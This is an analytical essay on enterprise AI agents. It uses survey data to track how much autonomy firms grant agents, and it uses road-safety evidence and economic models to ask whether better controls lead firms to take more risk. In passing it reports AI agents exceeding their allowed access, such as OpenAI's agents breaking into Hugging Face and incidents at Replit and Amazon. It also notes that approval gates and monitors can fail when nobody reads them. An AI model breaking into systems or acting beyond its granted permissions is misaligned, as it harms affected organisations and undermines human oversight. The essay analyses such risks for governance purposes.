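Firms can use agents more without giving them much autonomy. In the Stack Overflow survey, 63% said they rarely or never let agents complete tasks without a person, though there is no earlier figure to compare this with. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May survey of 60 technology executives at large US firms, none of which fully allowed agents to act autonomously. Wholesalers used AI for 35 of the survey's 75 tasks, more than retailers or construction firms, but all the wholesalers limited agents to looking up information.

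KPMG's one series on autonomy tracks the share of companies that require people to validate agents' output, which rose from 22% in early 2025 to 63% a year later. In both quarters, more companies required validation than had deployed agents, so some were probably describing a policy for agents they did not yet run. The rise therefore doesn't mean that agents lost freedom they once had.

The news site VentureBeat asks more directly whether organisations would let an agent change a live system based on automated tests alone. In July 2026, 75% of respondents at organisations with autonomous agents said that theirs already allowed this for some changes or was working to allow it within a year. In August the figure was 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to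 42%.

VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) reports that in June, 66% of respondents allowed such changes or were building towards them. That figure appears to include organisations with no autonomous agents. Excluding those organisations would bring it close to July's 75%, so the fall seems to have happened in August. The June and August answers can be compared across all respondents.

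| | June (157 respondents) | August (140 respondents) |
|---|---|---|
| Already allow some unreviewed changes | 34% | 27% |
| Building towards it within a year | 33% | 20% |
| Rule it out for the foreseeable future | 22% | 35% |

The seven-point fall in the share of organisations that already allow unreviewed changes could easily be chance, but the 13-point fall in the share building towards it is harder to explain that way. Firms therefore seem to have changed their plans more than what they currently allow.

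Even the change in plans may come partly from who answered. The respondents are VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the group changes each month. People with the final say on AI purchases made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group, but this doesn't explain the fall, because the share of them allowing or building towards unreviewed changes also dropped, from 88% to 61%. The two groups probably differed in other ways too, since use of OpenAI's evaluation tool rose from 31% to 59%, which would be unusually fast growth for a single month.

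The failure figures also suggest that the July and August surveys sampled different mixes of firms. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations test before release said that an agent or AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of a customer. The July figure was 49%, according to Renascence's *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026). Since the question covers the previous 12 months, the figure should change little from one month to the next.

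VentureBeat's respondents still report far more autonomy than the executives PYMNTS surveyed. Company size doesn't explain the gap, because in June larger organisations were slightly more willing than smaller ones to allow unreviewed changes (70% against 64%, including those still building towards it). The wording of the survey questions probably matters more. A wholesaler that lets an agent restart a test server could count as allowing some low-risk changes, but not as fully allowing autonomous action.

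### Models, tools or incidents

If reliability were the main constraint, autonomy should jump soon after better models come out, according to the table of predictions for the economic models. None of these series shows such a jump. KPMG's deployment figure was flat in spring 2026 and VentureBeat's respondents became more cautious in August, while models kept improving. The longest Claude Code turns grew, but smoothly across releases.

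However, firms may take a long time to adopt new models. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working AI system in the previous year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45% either saw performance drop and had to rework the application or went back to the old model. So only about a quarter of all respondents had replaced a model and found the new one at least as good. The survey did not cover why companies switched, and some may have wanted a cheaper model instead of a better one.

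Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that engineers tailor an application to the model they started with, so switching to a newer model can make the application worse. Firms may therefore switch at different times, which weakens the prediction that firms with the same supplier will extend autonomy at the same time.

The evidence on new tools is mixed. In VentureBeat's August survey, more firms used OpenAI's evaluation tool, but fewer planned to let tests replace human review. A simple version of the controls explanation predicts the opposite. KPMG, which sells advice on governing AI, links the growth in deployment to stronger guardrails. It found that the share of leaders confident that they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73% between the second and third quarters of 2026. But the share with monitoring dashboards rose only from 66% to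 70%. The share of companies that review costs before approving a project rose more, from 61% to 74%, but a cost review doesn't prevent an agent from issuing a wrong refund.

The August fall came just after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so incidents are the explanation that best fits the timing. Plumb writes that the data do not establish a cause, and rules out only Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's September essay calling for slower AI development, because it appeared after the survey.

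Firms whose agents have failed seem to give agents more autonomy than other firms do. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, on the July results, reports that firms whose agents had passed tests and then failed customers trusted the tests less but were moving faster towards unreviewed changes. According to Renascence's headline, 85% of these firms are cutting human review, compared with 75% of all firms with agents in that survey. The failures probably didn't cause this difference. A company with 50 agents has more chances to fail a customer than a company with two, and is also more likely to be committed to automation.

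### Why trust might fall while models improve

If the August fall was real, one explanation based on reliability is that firms may see more failures from a better model because they give it more to do. If the retailer's agent handles 1,000 refunds a month and gets 2% wrong, it makes 20 mistakes. A new model that errs half as often but handles 5,000 refunds makes 50. Tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that failures can also remain unpredictable as they become rarer. Princeton's summary of that work recommends minimum standards for consistency and safety before deployment.

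The controls explanation can account for the fall if firms learned from the news that they had overestimated their safeguards, as Replit and Amazon did from their own incidents.

The verification explanation fits the August survey best, because firms were using automated tests more while becoming less willing to rely on them alone. In June, only 5% of VentureBeat's respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that test results did not match what happened in real use. But full trust had risen to 13% in July, a month before plans for unreviewed changes fell.

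Spending plans also changed less than the answers about autonomy did. From July to August, the share that expected reliability spending to grow most in human review fell from 31% to 30%, while the share that chose automated evaluation rose from 19% to 21%. If firms had firmly decided to keep people in charge, we might expect more of them to plan extra spending on human review.

### What forecasters expect to hold firms back

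In the best-known forecast, the research and advisory firm Gartner expects firms to cancel more than 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, attributes the expected cancellations mainly to unclear value and governance failures as costs rise. Blake does not include unreliable models among the main reasons, though the cost of checking their work can make a project's value unclear.

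Cancellations are a poor measure of autonomy, since a firm that cancels four weak projects out of ten may give the other six more freedom. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, 2026) reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals, but this doesn't confirm the forecast because it counts firms rather than projects. If 100 firms have ten projects each and 55 firms drop one, more than half of the firms have abandoned a project but only 5.5% of the projects are gone.

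Gartner's later forecasts assume different bottlenecks. In January 2026 it wrote that AI in large firms would fail to scale without orchestration platforms, a "control layer" that coordinates agents. This is close to the view that missing controls hold firms back. Appian, which sells software for automating business processes, offers the report to potential customers. Gartner also expects the cost of running agents' models to rise fivefold by 2028, according to Blake. If that means the cost per task, fewer tasks will be worth delegating, but if it means total spending, the increase could simply reflect wider use.

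In a Gartner poll reported in ITPro's *Is enterprise agentic AI adoption matching the hype?*, 31% of respondents planned to wait until the technology had developed before investing further. This gives the reliability explanation some support, though respondents may have been waiting for better models, better control tools or both.

Deloitte cites estimates that the market for autonomous agents will grow from $8.5 billion in 2026 to $35 billion in 2030. It predicts that the 2030 figure could be 15% to 30% higher, or as much as $45 billion, if firms orchestrate agents better and deal with the risks. The market would roughly quadruple even without those improvements, so most of the forecast growth doesn't depend on them.

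VentureBeat's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* predicts a "retrofit cycle", in which firms that have already released agents spend more on controlling them. This assumes that missing controls do not stop firms from deploying agents. Much of the new spending would go to agents that already act alone, so the market for controls could grow quickly without firms giving agents any more autonomy.

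In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their position is broader than the controls explanation because organisational change includes new jobs, habits and rules as well as permissions and logs. It suggests that delegation will grow steadily but unevenly, with software ahead of work that is harder to check.

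Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, makes the opposing case in *Situational Awareness*. Early AI systems take a lot of work to fit into a company, but he expects firms to be able to bring in later agents much as they would hire remote employees. These agents could arrive before firms have finished integrating the earlier systems, and the economic gains would then come suddenly. A retailer might apply its existing spending limits and spot checks for staff to such an agent, so the lack of special controls for agents would matter less.

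Current usage only partly tests this argument. OpenAI's staff delegate far more to Codex than staff at other organisations with access to the same product, so capability has not yet removed the differences between firms. Aschenbrenner could reply that today's agents are not yet good enough to count, and Fable 5.2 supports that reply by failing more than half of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The argument is weakest where a person must approve an action for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, as in Claude Code sessions configured for US health-privacy law.

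## Whether better controls make deployment safer or riskier

If firms spend more on controls, each action an agent takes should become less dangerous. But a firm that feels safer may let its agents take more actions, or riskier ones. That response could cancel some or all of the safety gain, or even raise the overall risk above where it started. Economists call this *risk compensation*, or the Peltzman effect, and much of the evidence on it comes from road safety.

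### Evidence from drivers

The effect is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who published a study in 1975 of the first US car safety rules, from 1966. The rules required devices including seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that highway deaths would have been 20% higher without these devices, but Peltzman's study found no reduction in deaths. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he recalls that the rules led to more accidents but less harmful ones, so the number of drivers killed stayed the same. He now calls the study a "primitive piece of work" and says that critics dispute the size of drivers' response, not the theory behind it.

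Later studies of ordinary drivers mostly found that riskier driving offset only part of the safety gain, or that any offset was too small to detect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but the safety devices' engineering benefits far outweighed it. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a larger, though imprecisely measured, response that weakened the effect of safety rules on deaths. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant evidence that drivers compensated with riskier driving, and found that seat belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the US road safety agency estimated.

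*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended that work to 2019. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%. Most versions of the analysis found no increase in pedestrian and cyclist deaths, which should have risen if belts made drivers more reckless. The exceptions were mainly versions that gave more weight to states with larger populations.

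The results for newer devices differ. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster. But Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026), in *AI at the Wheel*, found that driver-assistance systems reduced the risk of an accident by 11% to 14%, and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third.

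Some of this research is much more reliable than the rest. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) argues that studies based on police reports cannot measure compensation, because the reports leave out drivers who avoided a crash. Lists of AI incidents similarly omit cases where an incident was avoided. The seat-belt studies avoid this problem by comparing states, and the driver-assistance study avoids it by covering every registered car in Texas over nine years.

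The clearest evidence that people offset safety improvements by taking more risks comes from racing. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) found in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* that drivers in NASCAR, the American stock-car series, took more risks in safer cars. A 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, which was not enough to increase injuries, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). In Formula One, riskier driving seems to have cancelled the whole gain. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

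Risk compensation should be greatest where extra risk brings a large reward. Driving slightly faster may win a race, but it saves a commuter only a minute. A firm gains little by removing the approval gate from an agent that drafts meeting notes, but it may gain a lot by removing the gate from one that pays suppliers if a competitor has already automated the same work.

### A model of how firms might respond

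A simple model shows when better controls lead to more failures. It comes from a debate about AI developers and catastrophic risk, but it can also describe a firm that is deciding how much autonomy to grant. Let *C* be the autonomy the firm grants and *S* the quality of its controls. Then

chance of avoiding a serious failure = e^(−C/S)

payoff if no failure occurs = C + k

The payoff after a failure is zero, so *k* is what the firm would lose in a failure if it had granted no autonomy. The firm chooses *C* to maximise e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

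A little more autonomy increases the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of receiving it by a proportion 1/S. The firm stops where the two are equal, at C = S − k. If *S* is below *k*, it grants no autonomy at all. With k = 1, doubling the quality of controls has these effects:

| | Controls (S) | Autonomy (C) | Chance of avoiding failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controls | 2 | 1 | 61% |
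| Better controls, and the firm responds | 4 | 3 | 47% |
| Better controls, with autonomy unchanged | 4 | 1 | 78% |

With the better controls, the firm could double its autonomy to 2 and keep the same 61% chance. But at 2, more autonomy would still raise the payoff at a proportional rate of 1/3 per unit of autonomy and lower the chance at a rate of only 1/4, so the firm continues to 3. This is a sound choice because its expected payoff rises from about 1.2 to 1.9.

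This result holds only if the firm can still grant more autonomy. A refund agent that already pays every refund without review can't be given more autonomy over refunds. If the limit is C = 3, the firm reaches it at S = 4, and any further improvement in controls makes failure less likely. The chance of avoiding failure returns to 61% at S = 6 and reaches 78% at S = 12. Similarly, few people died in air crashes when planes were too dangerous for most people to use, and once flying was common, further improvements made each flight safer. But a firm can raise the limit by giving the agent new kinds of work.

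The model also assumes that a control helps in the same proportion at every level of autonomy, but many controls don't. A rollback system that restores deleted files makes an agent's existing work safer, but doesn't make it safer to let the agent email customers, because nobody can recall the emails. Controls like this give a firm less reason to extend autonomy.

### Whether fear of failure holds firms back

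Better controls lead a firm to take more risk only if fear of failure was holding it back. In the invoice example, the agent made 2% of payments wrongly and the automatic check stopped 75% of the wrong ones. A careful retailer that had left payments to an employee starts using the agent once the check is available, so the agent's wrong payments rise from none to five per 1,000 invoices. A less careful retailer that was already using the agent without a check sees wrong payments fall from 20 per 1,000 invoices to five.

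If all retailers are the same size and all of them buy the check, agents make fewer wrong payments in total as long as more than a quarter of retailers were already delegating to them. Counting the mistakes made by the employees who used to do the work lowers this threshold.

Many firms and users seem to have given agents autonomy without waiting for better controls, including the Claude Code users who switched off permission checks and the Avanade respondents who reported both wide autonomy and a need for better control. For them, a new control is likely to reduce risk. But 35% of VentureBeat's respondents in August ruled out letting agents change live systems without review for the foreseeable future. Better controls might change some of these firms' minds, and their agents would then cause failures that would not otherwise have happened.

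The effect of better controls therefore depends on what limits autonomy now:

- If missing controls are the main limit, firms will respond to better ones by delegating more, and will give up some or all of the safety gain.
- If the models are too unreliable for any control a firm could reasonably buy, better controls will change autonomy very little. They will mostly make the limited work that agents already do safer.
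- If firms are granting autonomy regardless, better controls will make that autonomy safer.

A vendor that says firms are slow to delegate because they lack controls therefore also implies that its customers will use its product to take more risk. The added risk may be worthwhile for them, as it is for the firm in the model, but that is not the same as making them safer.

Critics of the model object that AI developers are hardly holding back. If developers are already moving as fast as they can, safety work cannot speed them up, so it only reduces risk. Defenders can accept this for today's systems but expect it to change once a system offers enormous benefits and carries a serious danger. Even an eager developer would then have a reason to wait, and safety work could remove it. The same reasoning suggests that firms will respond to better controls by taking on more additional risk in payments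 or medicine, where an agent's mistakes do more harm, than in drafting or research.

Competition could make restraint less common. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers of a new system divide their computing power between performance and safety. In the model, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if safety becomes hard enough to achieve as performance improves. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster less likely, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. Firms that deploy agents are not in a race with a single winner, so the pressure on them is probably weaker.

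### Four effects of controls

So far, a better control has meant one that makes failure less likely. Some controls instead limit the damage from a failure, and others change only what the firm believes about its risk. The same model gives different results for each type. The table starts from S = 2 and k = 1, with the harm from one full-sized failure set to 1.

| What changes | Autonomy the firm grants | Chance of failure | Expected harm |
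|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 39% | 0.39 |
| A control halves the damage from a failure | 1.5 | 53% | 0.26 |
| A control catches more errors (S rises to 4) | 3 | 53% | 0.53 |
| The firm wrongly believes that S has risen to 4 | 3 | 78% | 0.78 |
| The firm discovers that S is still 2 | 1 | 39% | 0.39 |

Spending caps and separate backups limit the damage from each failure. The firm responds by accepting more failures, but in this example expected harm still falls. NASCAR seems to have had a similar experience. Sobel told ABC News, in *The New NASCAR*, that safer cars reduced injuries but increased the number of minor accidents.

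Some controls catch errors before they do damage, such as the invoice check, which prevents wrong payments, and an approval gate where the employee reads each request, which does the same. These controls make greater autonomy more attractive but don't reduce the damage a failure causes. In the example, the chance of failure rises by as much as it does with a control that halves the damage, but expected harm rises too, from 0.39 to 0.53. If the firm does not extend autonomy, these controls are clearly useful.

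An approval gate may reassure people while stopping almost nothing if the employee no longer reads the requests, and a dashboard may do the same if nobody watches it. A firm that counts these as real protection gives its agents as much autonomy as good controls would justify, but has only its old controls to contain the failures.

A firm can learn from logs, realistic tests and outside audits that its agents fail more often than it thought, or that they have access nobody intended. This can slow deployment, and it is the only case here in which a tool sold as a way to expand the use of agents could reduce it. These tools can also speed deployment if they show that an agent is safer than its managers feared.

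One product can have several of these effects. Monitoring reveals risk if an engineer investigates the alerts; otherwise it only reassures. These numbers illustrate the direction of each effect, not its likely size in a real firm.

### Trusting an automatic check too much

Controls can also change how carefully employees work. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, researchers gave drivers cars with driver-assistance features and filmed them. The drivers showed signs of disengagement once they became comfortable with the technology, according to Streetsblog's *Study* (2020). Maheshri and Winston criticise studies that use cameras in cars, because people may drive differently when watched and volunteers may be unusual. But being filmed would probably make most people more attentive, so drivers may disengage more when they are not being filmed.

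The Texas study still found fewer accidents overall, and insurers have received significantly fewer claims for cars with features such as automatic emergency braking, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). Drivers can pay less attention and still have fewer accidents if the technology prevents more crashes than their inattention causes.

The same comparison applies to an employee who reviews an agent's payments. Suppose the employee catches half of the errors, and the firm adds an automatic check that catches 75%. If the employee stays alert and the two miss errors independently, 12.5% get through. If the employee trusts the check and stops reading, 25% get through, which is still better than the 50% that the employee alone would miss. But if the check catches only 30%, then 70% of errors would get through once the employee stopped reading, which is worse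 than having no check.

Over-trust is therefore most dangerous when a good human reviewer comes to rely on a poor automatic check. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, so over-trust could not have made their reviews much worse. An accountant who knows the suppliers may be much more vigilant, so over-trust could do more harm.

### The argument that safety measures make failure worse

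Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, a paper with the subtitle "A Climb to Armageddon?", reach a more extreme conclusion. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. Refusing is the kinder choice, because she will then break a few bones instead of dying. Their argument about AI has the same structure:

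1. A safety failure will occur.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present as a puzzle an argument that we should not provide safety measures, and they consider three kinds of reply. Optimists expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Others hope to limit the damage when a failure comes. A third group argues that the overall consequences matter more than the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues respond that every safeguard depends on fallible people, that near-perfect safety gets harder to achieve, and that even a brief lapse could be disastrous once AI is powerful enough.

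The first premise, that failure is certain, is the weakest when applied to firms. Failure here means an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and few business agents are certain to cause one. If failure is only possible, a control can reduce the expected loss even if it makes the remaining failures worse. For example, a control that reduces the chance of a failure from 50% to 20% but doubles the damage still reduces the expected loss by a fifth.

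The argument also covers only the first failure. A retailer's agent will make many mistakes, and the retailer cares about their total cost. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a version of this problem in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, a town and a city. Saving the village makes the first attack larger, but it is plainly still right to save it. They reply that the AI case is less clear, because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway.

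Controls that limit damage weaken the second premise. If the retailer caps its agent's refunds at $1,000 a day, a failure in the third year costs no more than one in the first week. Cappelen and colleagues accept ordinary measures of this kind, as long as they do not encourage faster development of more powerful AI. They also exempt maintenance checklists and door locks, and concede that handles on the rock could be a good idea if they helped the climber slow her fall. Unlike the doomed climber, a firm can also stop at a safe height and stay there.

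The argument that better controls make deployment riskier is more convincing when a firm extends autonomy after a long run of good results and nothing limits the possible loss. Replit and Amazon tightened access after incidents. A control that only delays the first incident also delays that correction, possibly until the agent has access to much more.

### Rules for developers and for the firms that use their models

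Governments could require better controls instead of waiting for firms to buy them. Whether this helps may depend on which companies the rules cover, because a model's developer and the firm that deploys it both contribute to safety.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a deployer that adapts it. The two companies first agree how to share the revenue. The developer then sets the product's safety level, and the deployer can raise it. Revenue grows with the final safety level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The figures below assume an equal split of the revenue.

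| Minimum standard | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Deployer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A standard of 0.49 for the deployer makes the product less safe than the 0.50 it would have reached without the standard. The developer knows that the deployer must reach 0.49 even without help, so it saves money by doing nothing. The developer also does nothing under a standard of 0.40, which leaves the product even less safe. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing, so the standard has no effect. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both parties receive a share of the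 revenue, some weak standard for deployers reduces safety in this way.

In this example, standards for both the developer and the deployer double the level of safety and leave both better off. Each would benefit if both invested more, but without a rule binding the deployer to its promise, it does better by cutting back once the developer has invested.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that minimum safety standards don't reduce total safety investment. In the paper's setup, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use its model in a chatbot. A minimum standard for the firms changes nothing if it is below the level they would choose anyway. If it is higher, the firms invest more to meet it, and the developer invests at least as much as before. A minimum standard for the developer doesn't lower the total because the firms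 cut their own spending by no more than the developer's improvement is worth to them.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler costs and less direct treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too. In the earlier model, the parties divide the revenue before the developer invests, so the developer keeps its share even if it does nothing. In Tsoy's model, the developer invests first and then negotiates its fee, and it can charge more for a safer AI model because the firms have less work to do. A retailer that compares finished AI models before choosing one is closer to Tsoy's version.

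Neither result shows how regulation would affect autonomy. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, assumes perfect enforcement and warns that firms may abandon the AI model if the standard is too strict. Both models cover how much safety the parties pay for, but not a firm's decision to remove an approval gate once its agent is safer. A regulator worried about risk compensation could combine a minimum standard with a limit on autonomy, for example by requiring a person to approve payments above $10,000 however good the automatic check is. This would match the case in the first model where controls improve, autonomy stays the same and the chance of avoiding failure rises to 78%.

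### When others bear the loss

Fear of failure restrains a firm only if the firm expects to bear the losses. For example, Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. The rule protected drivers, but other people bore some of the risk created by how drivers responded to it.

A firm that passes most of its losses to others may also refuse to buy a control. The retailer that bore only $100 of each $2,000 loss did better without the $3 check. If controls are voluntary, the careful retailers may be the only ones to buy the check. They would start to delegate and add five wrong payments per 1,000 invoices, while the careless retailers would continue to make 20. The check would then increase the total number of wrong payments, even though that number would have fallen if every retailer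 had used the check.

Liability would lead the careless retailer to buy the check too, which would cut its wrong payments from 20 to five. Tsoy reaches a similar conclusion about fines. Under one simple cost formula in the model, quadrupling what each accident costs firms leads them to double total investment in safety, which halves the accident rate. Fines also make the technology less profitable, so some firms may adopt it more slowly. Tsoy's basic model puts these costs on the firms that use the AI, but the results are similar when the developer is liable.

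Insurance can weaken this incentive or restore it. Suppose an insurer covers $1,900 of each $2,000 loss and charges every retailer the same premium. A retailer that has already paid the premium has no reason to buy the check, just as if customers and suppliers were bearing the loss. But if the premium depends on the risk, the insurer would need to charge at least $38 per invoice without the check and $9.50 with it, a saving of $28.50, which is far more than the check costs. The insurer can offer the lower premium only if it can confirm that the check is running, so a firm may need good logs to get it.

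If the insurer excludes losses caused by AI agents, the retailer must bear those it is liable for. It would still delegate, but only with the check. An exclusion could therefore make a solvent firm more careful, but it has less effect on a firm that cannot pay. A retailer with $500,000 in assets that causes $5 million of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, and without insurance, the victims bear the rest. Such a firm may take the same risks as one with no liability, unless a regulator or a large customer requires it to be insured before its agents can act alone.

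California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, could affect how much developers expect to pay for harm to others. It will apply less directly to a retailer, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. When a retailer's refund agent causes harm, a court may have to divide the loss between the retailer, the model's developer and the company that supplied the payment system. The larger the retailer's share, the more reason it has to buy effective controls and test whether they work.
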